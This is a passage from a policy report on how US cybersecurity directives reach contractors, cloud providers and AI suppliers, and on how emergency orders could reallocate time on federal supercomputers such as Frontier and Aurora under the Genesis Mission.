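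### Signs that an order is failing

An agency may report a repair that it has not completed. The administrator may have installed the wrong version, or updated 40 servers and overlooked two. The clearest sign is a scan that still finds the flaw after the agency has reported it fixed. If an intruder got in before the update, even a clean scan is misleading, and strange logins may be the only sign of the intrusion. A central authority can also close an order too early if it accepts every agency's final report without checking a sample.

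Agencies can appear to meet a deadline by changing the facts they record. Under BOD 26-04, labelling an exposed machine as unexposed can extend the deadline from three days to 60. CISA can catch some wrong labels by comparing them with its own scans, unless the agency has blocked them. CISA should be suspicious if an agency's record of meeting deadlines improves while the scans find as many vulnerable machines as before.

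Too many orders can exhaust the people who carry them out. Between December 2020 and July 2021, DHS issued four emergency directives, on SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange, Pulse Secure and Windows printing software. Each was a reasonable response to a serious threat, but the same small teams in each agency had to handle all four. Signs of overload include late reports from agencies that are normally punctual and a growing backlog of older flaws. BOD 26-04 may relieve some of the strain by letting agencies postpone minor repairs. The relief will depend on how many flaws qualify for the three-day deadline, and AI is likely to increase that number.

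Finally, an order can damage the work it was meant to protect. An update may stop a program that depends on the old version, so administrators normally try it on a copy of the system, then install it on a few machines at a time. A three-day deadline leaves little time for such testing. CISA's guidance tells agencies to contact it if they would have severe difficulty installing a particular update, but an agency may not discover the difficulty until its system fails. The centre therefore needs to ask about outages as well as repairs, because a dashboard that tracks only flaws will record a success even if a department installs an update on Friday and cannot pay benefits on Monday.

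## Reaching assets that contractors run or own

CISA addresses BOD 26-04 to agencies, but on many government systems a company's employees install the updates. How an order reaches them depends on the company's relationship with the government.

| The company's position | Who receives the order | What binds the company | What it risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs a system for an agency | The agency | Its contract | A lower fee or the loss of the contract |
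| It sells a service from its own machines | The agency, although certification rules go straight to the company | Its contract and the rules of certification | The certificate, the contract or all federal sales |
| It owns machines that do no government work | The company | A statute | A fine or prosecution |

### Passing an order through a contract

BOD 26-04 does not apply to contractors. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a law firm's alert, CISA instead told agencies to review their contracts so that companies that support or operate agency systems can help the agencies comply. The alert predicts that agencies will start writing the new deadlines into statements of work, the part of a contract that describes what the company must do.

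Suppose a company runs a civilian department's benefits system, and CISA sets the department a binding deadline for a repair. The department's chief information officer can ask the company to make the repair, but only a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and amend federal contracts, can add to the company's duties. If the contract already requires the company to meet CISA's current deadlines, the chief information officer only has to pass on the date. If it requires only monthly updates, the company may make the repair as a favour or wait for an amendment.

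The type of contract affects how quickly it can be amended. Many federal service contracts let the contracting officer change the work without the company's consent if the change is within the contract's general scope. The company must do the changed work and can claim a higher price afterwards. The government's standard terms for commercial services require both sides to agree to a change in writing, so a supplier could still be bargaining when a three-day deadline passes. An agency that waits until a flaw appears to read its contracts will probably be too late.

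Subcontractors add delay because the government has no contract with them. If the company in the example rents servers from a hosting firm, and the hosting firm pays someone else to install updates, the order must pass through three contracts. If each step took a day, the work would begin as the deadline expired. The main contractor can avoid this by putting the same deadlines in its subcontracts and giving the department a phone number for the people who do the work.

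### The Energy Department's laboratories

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories under management and operating contracts. A company, a university or a partnership of the two supplies the managers and staff, and the department reimburses its allowable costs and pays it a fee. For example, UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its supercomputers.

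Each contract includes a list of departmental directives that the contractor must follow. The contracting officer can add a directive without the contractor's agreement, but must first give notice and allow 30 days for the contractor to explain the effect on costs, schedules and technical work. That is workable for a new rule on storing chemicals, but CISA's shortest deadline is three days. The department can avoid the delay by including in the list a general duty to carry out cybersecurity instructions as they arrive. CISA's order then goes to the department, which passes it through its programme and site offices to the laboratory without amending the contract.

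These contracts give the department more influence than an ordinary purchase would. The department owns the machines, so a contractor cannot refuse it access to them. It also pays for repairs, so the contractor has little financial reason to resist them. It can also reduce the contractor's fee for poor performance or decline to extend the contract.

Dismissing the contractor is a weak threat in an emergency. Choosing a replacement takes many months, and the new contractor normally hires most of the existing staff, so the engineers who failed to install an update would probably still be there.

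### Contractors and classified systems

For national security systems, how far an order reaches depends on the wording of NSPM-12. Section 5 allows the National Manager to issue emergency directives about systems, "including such systems used or operated by another entity on behalf of an agency". Section 3, which governs ordinary CNSS directives, does not contain these words. A contractor might argue that the White House left them out deliberately, and that only emergency directives cover its machines.

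The definitions weaken this argument. NSPM-12 uses the U.S. Code's definition of "national security system", which includes systems that a contractor uses or operates on an agency's behalf. A contractor-run system that meets the other tests is therefore already a national security system, and an ordinary directive can cover it. The extra words in section 5 probably just make this explicit for emergencies.

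A narrower gap remains in Section 3, which obliges agencies that "own or operate" national security systems to comply with CNSS directives. If a company both owns and operates a classified system for an agency, the agency arguably does neither, so the obligation may not apply. Agencies must also keep an inventory of the systems they "own or operate", and the company's system could be missing from it. CNSS could close the gap by adding a sentence to its rules stating that an agency is responsible for every system run on its behalf.

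Under both sections, the directive goes to the head of an agency through a senior technology or security officer. Neither section lets CNSS or the National Manager give orders directly to a company, so an agency needs suitable contract terms for a contractor's classified system, just as it does for a public website.

### Companies that sell a service

FedRAMP can change its rules once to require all the cloud companies it has certified to repair a flaw in the software they rent to the government. Alternatively, the government could ask hundreds of contracting officers to amend their agreements with cloud companies.

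Six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date when its new rules on finding and repairing flaws become compulsory from June 2027 to December 2026. It did so because the monthly scans that most certified providers relied on could not support CISA's new deadlines. It also shortened the grace period, which had been due to end in January 2028. A provider that is not ready can keep its certificate during the grace period under a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certificate.

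The rules for providers are stricter than CISA's in two respects but allow some flexibility. Providers must work out whether an attacker could probably reach each flaw over the internet, whereas CISA asks only whether it is publicly exposed. They must also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. However, they may postpone the full repair by reducing the danger, for example by making the flaw unreachable from the internet, and may miss the deadline for a flaw in CISA's catalogue if they have a valid technical reason. This flexibility is sensible because a hasty update could interrupt service for thousands of customers at once, but it leaves agencies dependent on a company's judgement about the agencies' risk.

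Certification only influences companies that want to keep selling to the government. A small provider might find the new rules too expensive and leave the federal market. Revoking certification also hurts customers, because a department that runs its payroll on the service has to move the payroll elsewhere.

An individual agency can end its contract. If it terminates for convenience, because it no longer wants the service, it normally pays for completed work and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the company expected. If it terminates for default, because the company broke the contract, it can charge the company the extra cost of a replacement. An agency that wrongly alleges a default usually pays as if it had terminated for convenience.

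### Excluding a supplier

Sometimes the problem is the supplier itself, not a flaw it could repair. DHS used a directive against Kaspersky in 2017, and Congress created a more general procedure the next year in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

The Act created a council of purchasing, security and intelligence agencies, led by an official from OMB. The council can recommend an exclusion order, which stops agencies from buying a supplier's products, or a removal order, which requires agencies to remove those products from their systems. The supplier normally receives notice of the recommendation and has 30 days to respond.

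The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Defense Department and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence community and its most sensitive systems. Banning a supplier from the whole executive branch therefore takes three orders, which the supplier can ask a federal appeals court to review.

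Contractors have to look for new orders themselves. Standard contract terms require them to search the government's contracting website at least every three months and to report within three business days if they discover that they have supplied a banned product. They must also impose these duties on subcontractors, so an order can reach a component maker that has never dealt with the government. However, a contractor that searched the day before an order was published might not notice it for almost three months.

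This procedure suits long-term concerns about a supplier, such as a foreign government's influence over it. It is too slow for an attack in progress, and it cannot force a company to provide something.

### AI suppliers under NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, a week before NSPM-12, Trump signed a memorandum that sets conditions for companies supplying AI to military, intelligence and other national security users. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

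The memorandum refers to the capability to disable a system, and removing that capability requires more than a promise not to use it. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can always stop the servers, even if the contract makes doing so a breach. To remove the capability, an agency would need a copy of the model on machines it controls and staff who can run it without the company's help. Developers may resist handing over a copy because the model is their most valuable property and each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

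Using several suppliers is a partial remedy. NSPM-11 also directs defence and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt models from multiple vendors. If one company withdrew, an agency could switch to another company's model, though it would have to test the new model and perhaps rewrite software that relied on the old one.

NSPM-11 requires approval for material changes to the government's copy of a model. This rule is meant to keep the system reliable, but it may conflict with security orders. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model will want to repair every copy at once, and an agency with nobody on duty to approve the change could miss a three-day deadline. The agency could approve urgent security repairs in advance and test them afterwards.

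The memorandum requires the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. The main contractor would probably replace that subcontractor to save its own contract, so the government can put pressure on a company it has never hired directly.

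Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing. The head of the agency must personally report each waiver to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Waivers are necessary because terminating a contract can cause the harm that the policy is meant to prevent. An intelligence agency that dismissed the supplier of its main translation model would lose the model, as it would if the supplier switched it off.

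Most of the policies describe what agencies should do, so a company may struggle to tell whether its own conduct is inconsistent with them. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the targets as AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That reading is plausible, but the memorandum does not mention usage limits. A company does not breach its contract by relying on a limit it negotiated into it, so an agency would probably have to terminate for convenience and pay accordingly.

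On 20 November 2026, Trump again used main contractors to reach subcontractors, in an order about congressional requests for contractors' communications with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, the order requires agencies to make main contractors responsible for their subcontractors' compliance.

### Private machines and the Defense Production Act

None of these instruments affects a company that does no government work, because it has no contract to amend or certificate to lose. As the steel case showed, a President cannot simply take its machines. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a President more limited powers over private business.

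The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act therefore does not let a President take ownership of a company's data centre. The President still has Title I, which covers priorities and allocations. A priority order requires a company to accept a contract that the President considers necessary for national defence and to perform it before its other work. An allocation order goes further and directs how companies distribute materials, services or facilities.

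The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that, to use this power, the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In the text of the Act, these findings concern control over the general distribution of a material, so a single order to one data centre may not need them.

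In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would allow priority orders only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would rule out routine use, although the President can declare a national emergency himself.

#### Whether Title I is in force

Congress keeps moving the Act's expiry date. Most of the Act lapsed in October 2025. Congress restored it in November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September, as National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports.

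The administration has since acted as though the Act is in force. On 22 October Trump used it to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, but through financial incentives, which come under a different title. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) is better evidence for Title I, because it sets up procedures for priority and allocation orders about energy and was due for publication on 4 December. Title I therefore appears to be in force, but only until 11 December unless Congress acts. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension of expiring programmes, perhaps to January or March 2027, among the likely outcomes.

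These short extensions make the Act an unreliable basis for a standing arrangement, because the power to borrow private computers might lapse shortly before a crisis in which the government planned to use it.

#### Whether computing time is a service

The Act does not mention computing time, but it defines services broadly, as effort needed for a list of activities that includes national defence programmes in general. It defines national defence to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Act to give priority to contracts for vaccines. Running epidemic models on a rented machine seems close enough to that use to qualify.

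The government has the stronger argument that its power covers rented computers, though no court appears to have decided the point. Although "effort" suggests people's work and a customer who rents a computer mainly gets the use of equipment, engineers operate the machine for the customer. The allocation power also extends beyond services to facilities.

The Commerce Department's rules for industrial orders create a more practical obstacle. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company can reject a priority order for a service it doesn't perform or has provided only for its own use for the past two years. If it has sold some of the service, it must accept priority orders up to the amount sold.

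Suppose a company owns 10,000 accelerators, has rented out at most 6,000 over the past two years, and has always kept the other 4,000 for training its own models. The government could probably claim the 6,000 with a priority order, displacing the company's customers. It would need a special direction or an allocation order for the rest. A company that had never rented out any machines could reject an ordinary priority order. The government would therefore find it easiest to reach cloud companies and hardest to reach an AI developer that builds a data centre for its own use only.

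Title I is also a poor tool for security. The government can use it to get priority for computers or for a repair company's engineers, but it doesn't clearly allow an official to order a private firm to patch its own servers. Some regulators have that power in their own industries. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, has issued compulsory cybersecurity directives to pipeline operators since 2021. No equivalent power covers private computing in general.

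### Australia's emergency powers

Australia's Parliament gave the government this kind of power over important private systems in 2021, when it added Part 3A to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. Part 3A covers sectors such as energy, banking, health care, and data storage and processing.

Before the government can use Part 3A, the minister for home affairs must be satisfied that an incident affecting a critical infrastructure asset is under way, imminent or recent, and that there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no other federal, state or territory regulation offers a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorise three kinds of intrusion, with stricter conditions for the more severe kinds.

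| Power | What it allows | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information direction | The home affairs department requires a company to provide information | It is likely to help with a practical and effective response |
| Action direction | The department requires a company to do something, or to refrain from it | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the action is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
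| Intervention request | The Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence agency, acts on the company's computers itself | The conditions for an action direction apply, but such a direction would not work; the prime minister and the defence minister agree |

An intervention can include installing software, altering data or disconnecting a computer. The minister must normally consult the company before authorising an action or an intervention, but not if the delay would defeat the purpose. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. In 2024 Parliament extended the first two powers from cyber incidents to other serious incidents, but kept intervention limited to cyber incidents.

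Technology companies objected that officials who did not know their systems could make an attack worse. This is a strong objection to intervention in a large cloud network, where a mistaken change can spread quickly. It is much weaker against action directions, because the company's own engineers do the work. The requirement to try a direction first, unless it would clearly fail, partly answers the objection.

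Under the law, a data business counts as critical mainly if it serves governments or handles important data for other critical infrastructure. A private machine that only trains its owner's AI models would probably not qualify, but the government can direct non-critical assets in a covered sector when an incident harms a critical one.

Part 3A lets the government respond to incidents but gives it no general right to computing time. An official could use it to disconnect a compromised data centre, but not to run epidemic models on an unaffected one.

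### Who pays, and who answers for damage

A contractor will comply faster if it knows who will pay. The Energy Department normally reimburses the cost of an update at its laboratories. Under a fixed-price contract, a company that receives a change order can claim the cost of the extra work, but usually not the income it loses when that work takes staff away from other customers. A certified cloud company pays for its own compliance and tries to recover the money through its prices.

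Under the Defense Production Act, the government pays for what it orders, and a company may not charge more for a priority order than for comparable work. The company may still lose a customer whose project stops for a month to make room for the order.

That customer may also sue for breach of contract. The Act protects a company from liability for damage that results from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists this protection among the few provisions that do not expire with the rest of the Act, so it would remain in force if Title I lapsed.

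Section 707 of the Defense Production Act gives a company immunity from lawsuits but no right to repayment. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996). Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the government during the Vietnam War wanted it to reimburse them for settling veterans' claims, and the Court refused.

Contractors have a separate defence if they did what the government validly authorised and directed them to do, but it does not cover carelessness in how they did it. If a department tells a company to restart a server and the company restarts the wrong one, the company is responsible. Australia protects companies that follow an action direction in good faith, which reduces arguments during an attack about whether to obey.

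An agency should therefore put an urgent order in writing and state exactly what it requires. A vague telephone call to "secure the system" leaves the contractor unsure whether it will be paid and at risk of being held responsible if something breaks.

### Machines that serve government and private customers

Many cloud computers run work for several customers at once. One might host 40 virtual servers, five of which belong to a federal agency. A flaw in the software that separates them would affect all 40. The agency's order would cover only its own five, but the company could not repair the software for those five alone. When it restarted the machine, the private customers would lose service too. Most would benefit from the repair, and cloud contracts usually allow for urgent maintenance.

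Collecting evidence is harder because a shared machine's memory could contain private customers' data, which the agency has no right to see. Investigators doing the check for intruders under BOD 26-04 may want a copy of that memory. The company can search the memory itself and give investigators only the relevant parts, but then the agency has to trust the company's work, including on whether the company's own mistakes let the intruder in.

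An order to disconnect the machine would be the worst case, because it would take 35 customers with no connection to the government offline. Moving the five government servers elsewhere is better if the intruder has not spread, but it requires spare capacity that the company has already secured. Large cloud companies sell separate regions for government work partly for this reason. Separation makes orders simpler to carry out, but it costs more because the government and private customers cannot use each other's idle machines at busy times.

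## Deciding whose work runs on shared machines

Private customers on a shared cloud machine may lose service for an hour while the company repairs it, but users can lose weeks under an allocation order because it gives their machine time to someone else. No American official has a standing power to issue such orders to every agency, so each holder normally divides the time on its own machines, usually once a year.

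### How researchers get time now

The Energy Department (DOE) owns two of the largest public machines for open science, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Their operators measure computing time in node-hours. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and ten nodes running for five hours use 50 node-hours. Frontier has over 9,400 nodes and could supply about 82 million node-hours a year if it never stopped.

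The largest share of computing time goes to INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a programme open to researchers anywhere in the world. Oak Ridge's computing facility, OLCF (2026), reports that INCITE awarded 60 per cent of the available time for 2026 on Frontier, Aurora and the smaller Argonne machine Polaris. It chose 75 projects from 143 proposals, which together asked for over 141 million node-hours. Panels of scientists spent four months judging the proposals, and each facility checked whether the software was ready to run.

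A typical award on Frontier or Aurora is 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours, according to ALCF's *US DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals*. One group studying an HIV surface protein received 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier for 2026, equivalent to using the whole machine for about five and a half days.

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) follows the department's own priorities more closely. It receives 10 to 30 per cent of the time on each of the same machines, and on Perlmutter in California, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. Officials select projects based on reviewers' comments and the priorities of the department's offices. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* reports that in 2025 the department announced awards of over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects.

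ALCC's remit includes projects that "respond to national emergencies", but its annual application cycle makes that difficult. Applications for 2026–27 closed on 26 January, and the department promised decisions by 29 May. A health agency that discovered an epidemic in February would have had to wait a year for the next round.

The rest of the time goes mainly to reserves that the facilities' directors control. If INCITE takes its full 60 per cent and ALCC takes 10 to 30 per cent, 10 to 30 per cent remains. Researchers can apply for this remaining time whenever they like and often use it to test software before an INCITE application, according to OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). The *Call for Proposals* also suggests the directors' reserves or ALCC to people whose requests are too small for INCITE. A director's reserve is the quickest of the three for urgent work because it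 has no annual deadline.

The National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024, with other agencies and companies contributing computing time, data and AI models. The resource has no fixed share of the Energy Department's machines and depends on what the contributors offer.

| Programme | Share of Frontier and Aurora | Who chooses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
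| INCITE | Up to 60 per cent | An awards committee, after scientific review | Once a year |
| ALCC | 10 to 30 per cent | The department's Office of Science | Once a year |
| Directors' reserves | Most or all of the remainder | Each facility's director | At any time |
| National AI Research Resource | No fixed share | The foundation and the contributors | When they invite proposals |

### Who can set priorities in the Genesis Mission

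The Genesis Mission is a federal attempt to bring several agencies' research onto shared machines. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires the energy secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is to connect supercomputers, cloud services, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories.

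The energy secretary has the strongest position. He can set priorities within his department, as far as the law allows, and must bring its resources for the mission into one platform. Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, in charge of the mission on the day of the order, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Because the department owns the laboratory machines and can direct the contractors that run them, the secretary could probably move time from INCITE to the mission. He could also give the mission more time, and do so more quietly, by raising ALCC's share from 10 to 30 per cent and choosing projects that suit the mission.

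The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership", which in practice means issuing guidance and coordinating agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of senior officials. He can ask NASA to lend the mission a week on one of its supercomputers, but the order does not let him require it.

Under the order, the other agencies have one duty. Those that take part "shall use the Platform" for research on an agreed list of national challenges, consistent with the law, their missions and available funds. This duty requires them to use the Energy Department's machines, but not to hand over their own. Otherwise, the science adviser is to plan how to integrate whatever infrastructure the agencies have available.

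The expansion of July 2026 followed this pattern. More than 15 agencies together pledged over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). They promised research awards, data and facilities, while the Energy Department provides most of the computing. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, will combine its health and genetic records with the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. NASA said it was "exploring how" its missions, data and expertise could help, which suggests it was not acting under orders.

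The defence department is paying for some capacity of its own. It expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and more than $1.3 billion in the next, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Skinner, writing for the science policy organisation SSTI, reports that this includes a biosecurity computing environment developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The department planned to spend $30 million on it in 2026 and $150 million in 2027. With that much money, the department can buy computing instead of competing for it, but smaller agencies have to rely on what the Energy Department offers.

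Competition for computing time is likely to grow as these projects start. The challenges range from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components, and the executive order has no rule for ranking them when they need the same machine. The energy secretary controls the machines, so he makes the final decision by default.

### The mission's deadlines

The order gave the secretary 90 days, until 22 February 2026, to identify the federal computing, storage and networking available to the mission. It did not require him to publish the results, and it is unclear whether he did. The nearest public equivalent may be a March presentation, DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), which names 17 initial infrastructure partners for the American Science Cloud, the part of the platform that gives researchers access to computing and data. All 17 belong to the Energy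 Department's laboratories or facilities. These resources are the easiest to find because the department already controls them, so the list is little help in judging what NASA or the defence department could contribute.

The same presentation's timeline of supercomputers includes three that the department is adding in partnership with AMD or with Oracle and Nvidia. Such partnerships could complicate an allocation order, because if a company keeps a share of a machine's time under its agreement, the secretary can reassign only the department's share.

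The order gave the secretary 270 days, until 21 August, to seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" for at least one national challenge. The department demonstrated the platform a month early, on 22 July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that some of the audience were disappointed to be shown a pre-recorded video after several delays. About 278 research teams were to receive access to the platform, including its high-performance computing. The director of one national laboratory, whose staff had worked on the data side, said he looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges".

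The department could also point to Aires Tide, a test vehicle designed with AI and supercomputers. On 24 June NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear security administration, called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". Together, the vehicle and the video probably satisfy an order that asked the secretary only to "seek" a demonstration. They are weaker evidence that many agencies can share the machines. Much of the work behind the July demonstration went into a single sign-on, which lets a researcher from any partner institution enter the platform with one identity. This makes logging in easier, but two researchers may still want the same nodes on the same day.

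The first annual report was due by 24 November 2026. It goes to the President through the science adviser and the director of OMB, and the order does not require anyone to publish it. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Gil's office issued a progress report and a letter for the anniversary, and counts 297 teams at 369 institutions. It is unclear whether this progress report is the one the order requires. The required report must cover shared access to computing and any further authority the mission needs, so it would be the natural place for the secretary to ask for power over other agencies' machines.

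A shortage of money limits the mission more than the missing authority does, at least for now. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, but Congress had not passed the mission's 2027 funding by late November. Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft recommended at most about $467.8 million for work related to the mission. Gil told Wilkinson that funding limited the scale of the mission's impact.

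The Genesis Mission may reduce some scientists' funding even if they keep all their computing time. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes press claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If the claims are right, the effect could resemble an allocation order, since a research group that loses its grant cannot pay the people who would have used its time on the machine.

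### The roadmap for national security computing

Classified work needs machines that meet stricter security rules. Trump dealt with those machines separately in NSPM-11, which gave the science adviser and the director of OMB 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to draw up a roadmap to ensure "adequate access to advanced computing resources" throughout the national security agencies. They had to coordinate it with the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA.

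NSPM-11 does not require the roadmap to be published, and it is unclear whether it was finished on time. The roadmap should include new high-security facilities for AI and a range for testing AI systems, if Congress funds them. Building new capacity avoids taking computing time from existing users, but a data centre takes years to build and would not help in an emergency next month. The memorandum also does not define "adequate" or appoint anyone to divide existing capacity if two agencies claim that theirs is inadequate.

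### Volunteers in 2020 and a proposed reserve

The United States has shared its supercomputers in an emergency before, by asking for volunteers. On 22 March 2020 the White House, the Energy Department and IBM announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Its first members' machines had a combined speed of about 330 petaflops, or 3.3 × 10^17 operations per second. Membership later grew to 43 organisations, including national laboratories, NASA, universities and large cloud companies, with a combined speed of about 600 petaflops. The consortium supported over 100 projects.

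Researchers applied through one website. A panel of scientists judged the merit of each proposal, and another group matched the successful ones to suitable machines, usually within days rather than the months that INCITE takes. The members paid for the computer time they gave, and each could refuse a project.

The consortium is good evidence that a central body can allocate time quickly when holders agree, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they did not. Nearly every member had a reason to help against a pandemic that threatened its own staff, and directors had reserves to draw on. The 600 petaflops was the combined speed of the members' machines, and only part of the machines' time went to COVID-19 research. A less popular cause, or one that needed most of a machine for months, might have attracted fewer volunteers.

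Officials later tried to make the arrangement permanent. In October 2021 the National Science and Technology Council published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a coalition of public and private holders of computing resources that the government could mobilise in a crisis. Supporters compared it to the merchant marine, whose civilian ships the government can call on in wartime. The reserve would be an organisation rather than a fixed stock of idle machines, with a small central office to recruit members, negotiate agreements and run exercises before an emergency. The reserve apparently never became a permanent programme with its own funding.

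The agreements were the most useful part of the idea. A holder that signs one before an emergency can decide what it can spare, what it will charge and how much warning it needs. The government can then enforce the agreement as a contract, without needing a legal power to commandeer the machine. If the consortium's members had each promised 15 per cent of their capacity, the government could have counted on about 90 petaflops from the first day.

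### What an emergency order would cost other users

Suppose a machine supplies 80 million node-hours a year, with 60 per cent allocated to INCITE, 20 per cent to ALCC and 20 per cent to the director's reserve. An emergency order at the start of the year takes 15 per cent of the total, or 12 million node-hours, which is as much as 12 to 24 typical INCITE projects receive. The table gives each programme's share of the machine after the order.

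| How the machine finds the time | INCITE | ALCC | Director's reserve | Emergency work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 51 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| INCITE keeps all its time | 60 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| The reserve gives up all the time | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

With equal cuts, every programme loses 15 per cent of its time. Sparing INCITE cuts the other two by 37.5 per cent each, because the 15 points must come from the 40 they share. If the whole cut comes from the director's reserve, the reserve loses three-quarters of its time. That is the easiest choice administratively, since the director has probably not yet promised all of it, but it leaves little for the next emergency.

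The cuts are deeper if the order comes later. By the middle of the year, about half the node-hours are gone, so 12 million must come from the remaining 40 million. Equal cuts then take 30 per cent of what each programme has left. If INCITE is exempt, ALCC and the reserve lose 75 per cent of the 16 million node-hours they have left between them.

Cutting every project's computing time by the same percentage can be wasteful, even if it seems fair. A team that planned 100 short simulations can run 85 and still publish something, but a team with one long simulation may get nothing useful from 85 per cent of the time it needs. Postponing a few whole projects could therefore do less damage than shortening every project's time, though it is harder on the people whose work has to wait.

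The order should also specify how the time will be allocated, because 15 per cent of a year could mean 15 per cent of the nodes all year or the whole machine for 55 days. A permanent block of nodes suits epidemic forecasts that officials update every morning, while a single very large calculation may need the whole machine at once. Other users can keep working on the remaining nodes if the order reserves a block, but reserving the whole machine would stop all their work on it for 55 days.

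### Who should choose

Three decisions need different knowledge, so one person should not make them all. Deciding whether an epidemic deserves computing time more than fusion research does is a political judgement. A senior official who is accountable for that judgement should make it, such as the energy secretary for the Energy Department's machines or the President for machines in several departments.

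Scientists are better placed than a minister to choose among the epidemic projects, as they did in 2020. A minister might favour a famous university or a model whose forecasts suited him. The facility's staff should then decide which existing jobs to move, because they know which are almost finished and which would run equally well elsewhere. But they should not decide whether the emergency is serious enough to justify moving jobs, because they have an interest in protecting their regular users.

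### Notice and interrupted work

ALCC already takes time back from projects, and its procedure is a useful starting point. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out the rules, which are new for 2026. A project that has used less than 10 per cent of its time by 1 November loses a quarter of the unused balance, so one that had used 80,000 of its 1,000,000 node-hours would lose 230,000. In March, the slowest projects lose half of what remains. Project leaders receive an email two weeks before a reduction and can ask for an exemption up to one week before it.

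Two weeks is too long to wait in a fast epidemic, but the operator seldom has to stop a running job to make room. Large facilities commonly limit a single run to a day or two, and researchers queue again for the next. If the operator puts the emergency work at the head of the queue and lets current jobs finish, most of the machine becomes free within that limit. The rest of the order can then take effect after longer notice, giving teams time to revise their plans before they lose a large part of their allocation.

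When even a day is too long to wait, stopping a running program loses the work it has done since it last saved. Many large simulations periodically write a checkpoint, a copy of their current state from which they can restart. A program that does this every two hours loses one hour of work on average if the operator stops it at a random moment, or 1,000 node-hours if it runs on 1,000 nodes. A program that has run for 20 hours on the same nodes without saving loses 20,000 node-hours. Half an hour's warning would let many users save first, so a facility should test such warnings before it needs them.

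Some machines cannot be reassigned this quickly. A supercomputer that holds classified data has to stay separate from outside networks, and most epidemic researchers have no clearance to use it. A central authority that counted its processors as spare capacity would overestimate how much computing it could reassign.

### Compensation

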